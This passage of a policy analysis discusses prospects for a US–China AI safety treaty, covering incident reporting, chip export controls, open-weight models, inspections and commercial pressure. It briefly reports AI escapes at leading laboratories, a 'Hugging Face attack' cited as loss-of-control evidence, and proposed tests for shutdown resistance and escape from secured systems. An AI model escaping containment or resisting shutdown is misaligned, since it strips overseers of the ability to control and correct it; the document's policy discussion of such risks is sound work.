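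A reporting duty with consequences goes further than anything Washington has publicly proposed. It would demand little of China at present, because the best-documented escapes happened at OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute, so American companies would have to do most of the reporting. The United States could still benefit, because the same duty would apply to Chinese laboratories, and outsiders know very little about their accidents.

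China wants talks for reasons beyond learning about American accidents. The Center for American Progress argues that the Communist Party's core interest is staying in power, which a rogue AI causing chaos across the country would threaten. The party probably thinks it has its own laboratories under control and worries more about an American company rushing out a model under pressure from investors. Fudan University puts more weight on status. It reads Bessent's remarks in May as the first American recognition of China as a peer in AI, which Beijing would lose if the talks collapsed.

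Chinese state media have also attached conditions. In early September, the state broadcaster CCTV published a post asking for a distinction between genuine security threats and technological competition. It also demanded that the United States prove that any rules would bind its own companies, by investigating them and requiring outside audits. The Center for American Progress thinks the United States has already mostly met the second condition, since state prosecutors are investigating OpenAI and Illinois will require independent audits from January 2028. That assessment is generous, because the federal government was still keeping its framework for reviewing models secret.

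The first condition is harder to meet. Almost any limit on frontier AI affects both safety and competition, and the researcher Zilan Qian has noted that Chinese writers use "loss of control" in several senses. A short annex of concrete cases would help more than another abstract definition. The two governments could start by discussing whether the Hugging Face attack counts as loss of control.

### The obstacles

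#### Opposition to global rules

At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. By contrast, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs repeated on 28 September that the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI, though it was also willing to keep talking to Washington.

An agreement between two countries would avoid most of this dispute, because it would not be global regulation and Trump has already accepted a bilateral dialogue and incident channel. Opening the agreement to other states later would give China part of what it wants. UN members have to register their treaties with the UN anyway.

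The administration also controls American AI companies more than Trump's speeches suggest. The Center for American Progress describes the administration's secret review of new models as licensing in all but name. Officials used export rules to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks, and OpenAI agreed to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. Trump seems to object mainly to rules that foreigners write or that only Americans obey. A treaty could avoid both problems, but it would still have to overcome his reluctance to add guardrails that might make the United States lose its lead.

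#### The belief that AI decides national power

Trump told reporters in September that "whoever wins with AI wins," according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Bessent has called keeping the American lead "of utmost importance" and argued that this lead is why the United States can discuss AI with China. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but value AI so highly in their competition that bold joint action is very difficult.

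The more military and economic value a government expects from AI, the more danger it will accept to get ahead. For example, a government that values a lead at 10 points and a loss of control at minus 100 will race against a restrained rival as long as racing adds less than 10 percentage points to the risk of losing control. If it comes to value a lead at 30 points, it will accept up to 30 percentage points of added risk. Better evidence of danger may therefore not change its decision if its belief in AI's value is growing just as fast.

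Bessent gave a different reason in September: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Taken literally, this describes an assurance game, in which the United States would pause if it were confident that China would too. A Chinese commitment that inspectors could check would then meet his objection. Trump's remark is closer to the prisoner's dilemma, where the United States would race whatever China did. Officials also have reason to give the more cooperative explanation in public, so Bessent's words are weak evidence of what the administration would do if China offered to stop, and the way to find out is to ask China for that offer.

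A narrow treaty might threaten China's AI ambitions less than America's. The best American model was only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one on the Arena benchmark in March 2026, according to figures Fudan University cites, but private investment in AI was about 23 times as high in the United States. According to Fudan University, Washington's deeper fear is that China will be first to use AI throughout its industry. Limits on the largest training runs would restrict what American companies do best without affecting China's factories and robots. If so, the United States may be the side that wants something in return. China could offer steadier exports of rare earths, which Wu reports the White House was still pressing for in September.

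#### Chip export controls

Fudan University calls chips the most easily verified test of whether the two sides are sincere about the AI dialogue. In May 2026, Reuters reported that the US Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each. An H200 does arithmetic at about the same speed as an H100, so the full 750,000 would have increased China's estimated computing power by more than a quarter. Those chips could have supported 25 simultaneous training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP each.

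Few of those sales seem to have happened. American rules from January give the US government a share of the revenue and require the chips to pass through the United States for testing, where China suspects someone could tamper with them or install a back door. Bessent said in November that there was a "paucity of orders" because China was building its own chips. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the controls again, including on foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. On 24 November, Caixin reported that Washington had blacklisted Megaspeed and other firms in Southeast Asia.

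The simplest course is to leave export controls out of the treaty, as Singer and Sheehan recommend for the talks. Offering H200s would give Washington little leverage anyway if Beijing doesn't want them. But a treaty that limits compute still has to cover chips, because inspectors must count them, and smuggling already makes the count uncertain. Washington could link export controls to the treaty by allowing Chinese companies to rent restricted chips at sites that inspectors monitor. The companies would gain legal access, and the treaty's register would become more complete.

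The same suspicion would apply to chips that report their location to an American server, so engineers from both countries would need to examine any verification equipment together.

#### China's open-weight models

Developers around the world build products on Chinese open-weight models because the models perform well and cost little. Fudan University expects this to spread Chinese software tools and cloud services as well, so China has a strategic reason to keep publishing its models. In a speech at the launch of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China created, Xi's first point was openness and his second was that AI must stay secure, controllable and always under human control. Some experts took the second point as a hint that Beijing might restrict open models that proved dangerous.

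The United States has objected mainly to how Chinese companies make these models. White House officials accuse them of "distilling" American models, or training on their outputs without permission. The administration reportedly considered acting against Chinese open models, but American technology companies resisted. It eventually exempted the models from its review framework, so in September a Chinese open model faced fewer restrictions in the United States than an American closed one.

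That position will be hard to defend if an open model fails a control test, and it gives Washington a reason to want a common rule. The test-based rule described earlier, which treats open and closed models alike, would fit Xi's second point. China could accept it more easily if the treaty left distillation to trade negotiators.

#### Delegations and divided governments

Economic officials have led both delegations this year, which is an improvement on Geneva because Bessent and He Lifeng can reach their presidents. But neither runs an agency that tests models, and the AI talks now depend on how well the trade talks are going. Asia Society notes that the Treasury is not traditionally a major player in AI and that Bessent's staff is small. When a reporter asked in October when the dialogue would meet and who would attend, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs referred the question to the "competent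 department", without naming it.

Asia Society calls the underlying problem an "expertise-authority gap". In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) knows the most about testing frontier models, but it relies on voluntary agreements and cannot stop a release. In April 2026, the White House forced out its new director after four days because of an earlier job at Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to temporarily stop publishing its evaluations. The National Security Agency has more influence, but an intelligence service is an awkward partner for talks with China. China has a similar gap.

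The technical subgroups that Godek and Elmgren propose could help close the gap if they included testers from CAISI and a Chinese counterpart and reported to Bessent and He, who would supply the authority. Asia Society expects that a year or two of work would produce a layered arrangement of technical exchanges and small confidence-building measures. It expects these to start with cyber and biological misuse and to cover loss of control only "in the most optimistic scenario".

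Yuyuan Tantian reports another suggestion from California state senator Jerry McNerney: that California could go first while the federal government moves slowly. California cannot make a treaty, but it can write rules for the companies based there, including several of the leading AI companies. Chinese officials could study how those rules work before deciding what to ask of Washington.

#### Distrust of inspection

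The R Street Institute worries that limits bind only the side that obeys them. CCTV raises a similar concern on the Chinese side, demanding that American rules first prove effective on American companies. Each government also suspects the other's motives for wanting inspections. Washington accuses China of stealing technology, and Beijing regards export controls as an attempt to hold it back.

Secrecy within the American system also makes it harder to agree on a shared threshold. An executive order of June 2026 asks developers to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. Security agencies then test the model's hacking ability on a classified benchmark, and the result determines whether it counts as a "covered frontier model". The United States could hardly ask China to adopt a threshold while refusing to disclose it. Joint testing would need separate, unclassified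 tests, which should cover hacking, resistance to shutdown and escape from a secured system.

The United States could begin by sharing information about its own failures. The Center for American Progress proposes a technical briefing on the Hugging Face attack, with time for Chinese questions. Helen Toner of Georgetown University, a former OpenAI board member, thinks the attack is the most visceral evidence so far of what losing control of advanced AI could look like, and that an honest account of it could influence China a lot. A briefing would show Beijing what a useful incident report looks like, and Washington could then ask for the same, though the briefing itself would prove nothing about Chinese laboratories.

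The CCTV post also mentioned "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could cause serious harm. The phrase gives American negotiators a reason to ask what China has in mind, although a broadcaster's post is not an official proposal.

#### Commercial pressure

Companies in each country compete with one another as well as with foreign rivals. After the July incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic paused training new models, but they largely resumed once they had strengthened their safeguards. Neither could wait indefinitely without falling behind the other or Google.

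Commercial interests also influence what governments demand. American technology firms helped protect Chinese open models from restrictions. Nvidia wants to sell more in China, which reportedly provides around 5% of its revenue, down from more than 20%. Some developers dislike even voluntary model reviews because they see them as the start of licensing.

A treaty could relieve some of this pressure, since a company loses less by slowing down when its rivals must slow down too. Anthropic has asked for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing". An agreement among the companies alone might not be lawful, because competitors who agree to hold back products may break competition law. Governments can remove that risk by imposing the limit themselves. However, a limit would also protect whichever companies were ahead when it began, so smaller developers have some reason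 to distrust the leaders' support for one.

### Britain, the European Union and Russia

None of the three takes part in the dialogue. Britain has the most relevant experience, because its AI Security Institute tests frontier models and has published a detailed account of its own incident. The European Union already has binding rules for large models and is the only party to have ratified the Council of Europe's convention, so it would probably accept a new treaty's duties more easily than Washington would. ASML is also based there, and a chip register would be incomplete without it.

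Russia matters less for frontier models than for AI in nuclear command. President Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen for their first three-way meeting. According to EconoTimes, the leaders pledged a dialogue on nuclear risk but made no new arms control agreement. That dialogue would be a good place to negotiate rules on AI and nuclear launch, so that the American–Chinese text could focus on loss of control.

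### Pressure for an agreement

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter urging the US government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed it. The signatories know the technology well, and many of them would lose financially if it slowed down, which makes their warning more credible. But they did not specify how to pace development, so a government could endorse the letter without committing itself to anything.

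In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on the industry to pace frontier AI development and announced a precautionary slowdown at his company. He also warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, "creating significant national security risk". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also slowed development at his company and wrote that no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness.

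Amodei may be a poor messenger in Beijing. In May, during the Beijing summit, Anthropic argued in a report that advanced chips were essential for training frontier models and that Chinese laboratories could use loopholes in export controls to close the gap. CCTV attacked the company by name in the post that set out China's conditions. Chinese officials could easily see a call for pacing from Anthropic as another way of keeping China behind. The same proposal might be better received from scientists who work with both countries, such as those in the International Dialogues on AI Safety.

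The Communist Party's publications have become more alarmed about AI. In November, the party's theory journal, Qiushi, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Although the essay doesn't set policy, it makes it safer for Chinese officials to raise the subject and harder for Americans to argue that Beijing doesn't take it seriously.

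The main development in Washington is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with Trump on 29 September. Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

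The Accord binds no government and no Chinese company. Its auditors could still help a treaty, because they would already have access to the laboratories and experience checking them. Their audits would also partly meet China's demand for audits, if the companies let outsiders see the results.

In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), AP-NORC found that 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, while only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. A September Quinnipiac poll, cited by Our World in Data, found 73% somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival. These polls measure worry about AI rather than support for a treaty with China, and an opponent could say that people may fear both. The agreement across parties still helps, because a treaty needs votes from both to pass the Senate.

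Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judges that strong AI legislation has become much more likely, although AI did not seem to decide many races and any bill would still need Trump's signature. The new majority can hold hearings, fund research on verification and write incident-reporting rules into American law, but it cannot make a president negotiate with China.
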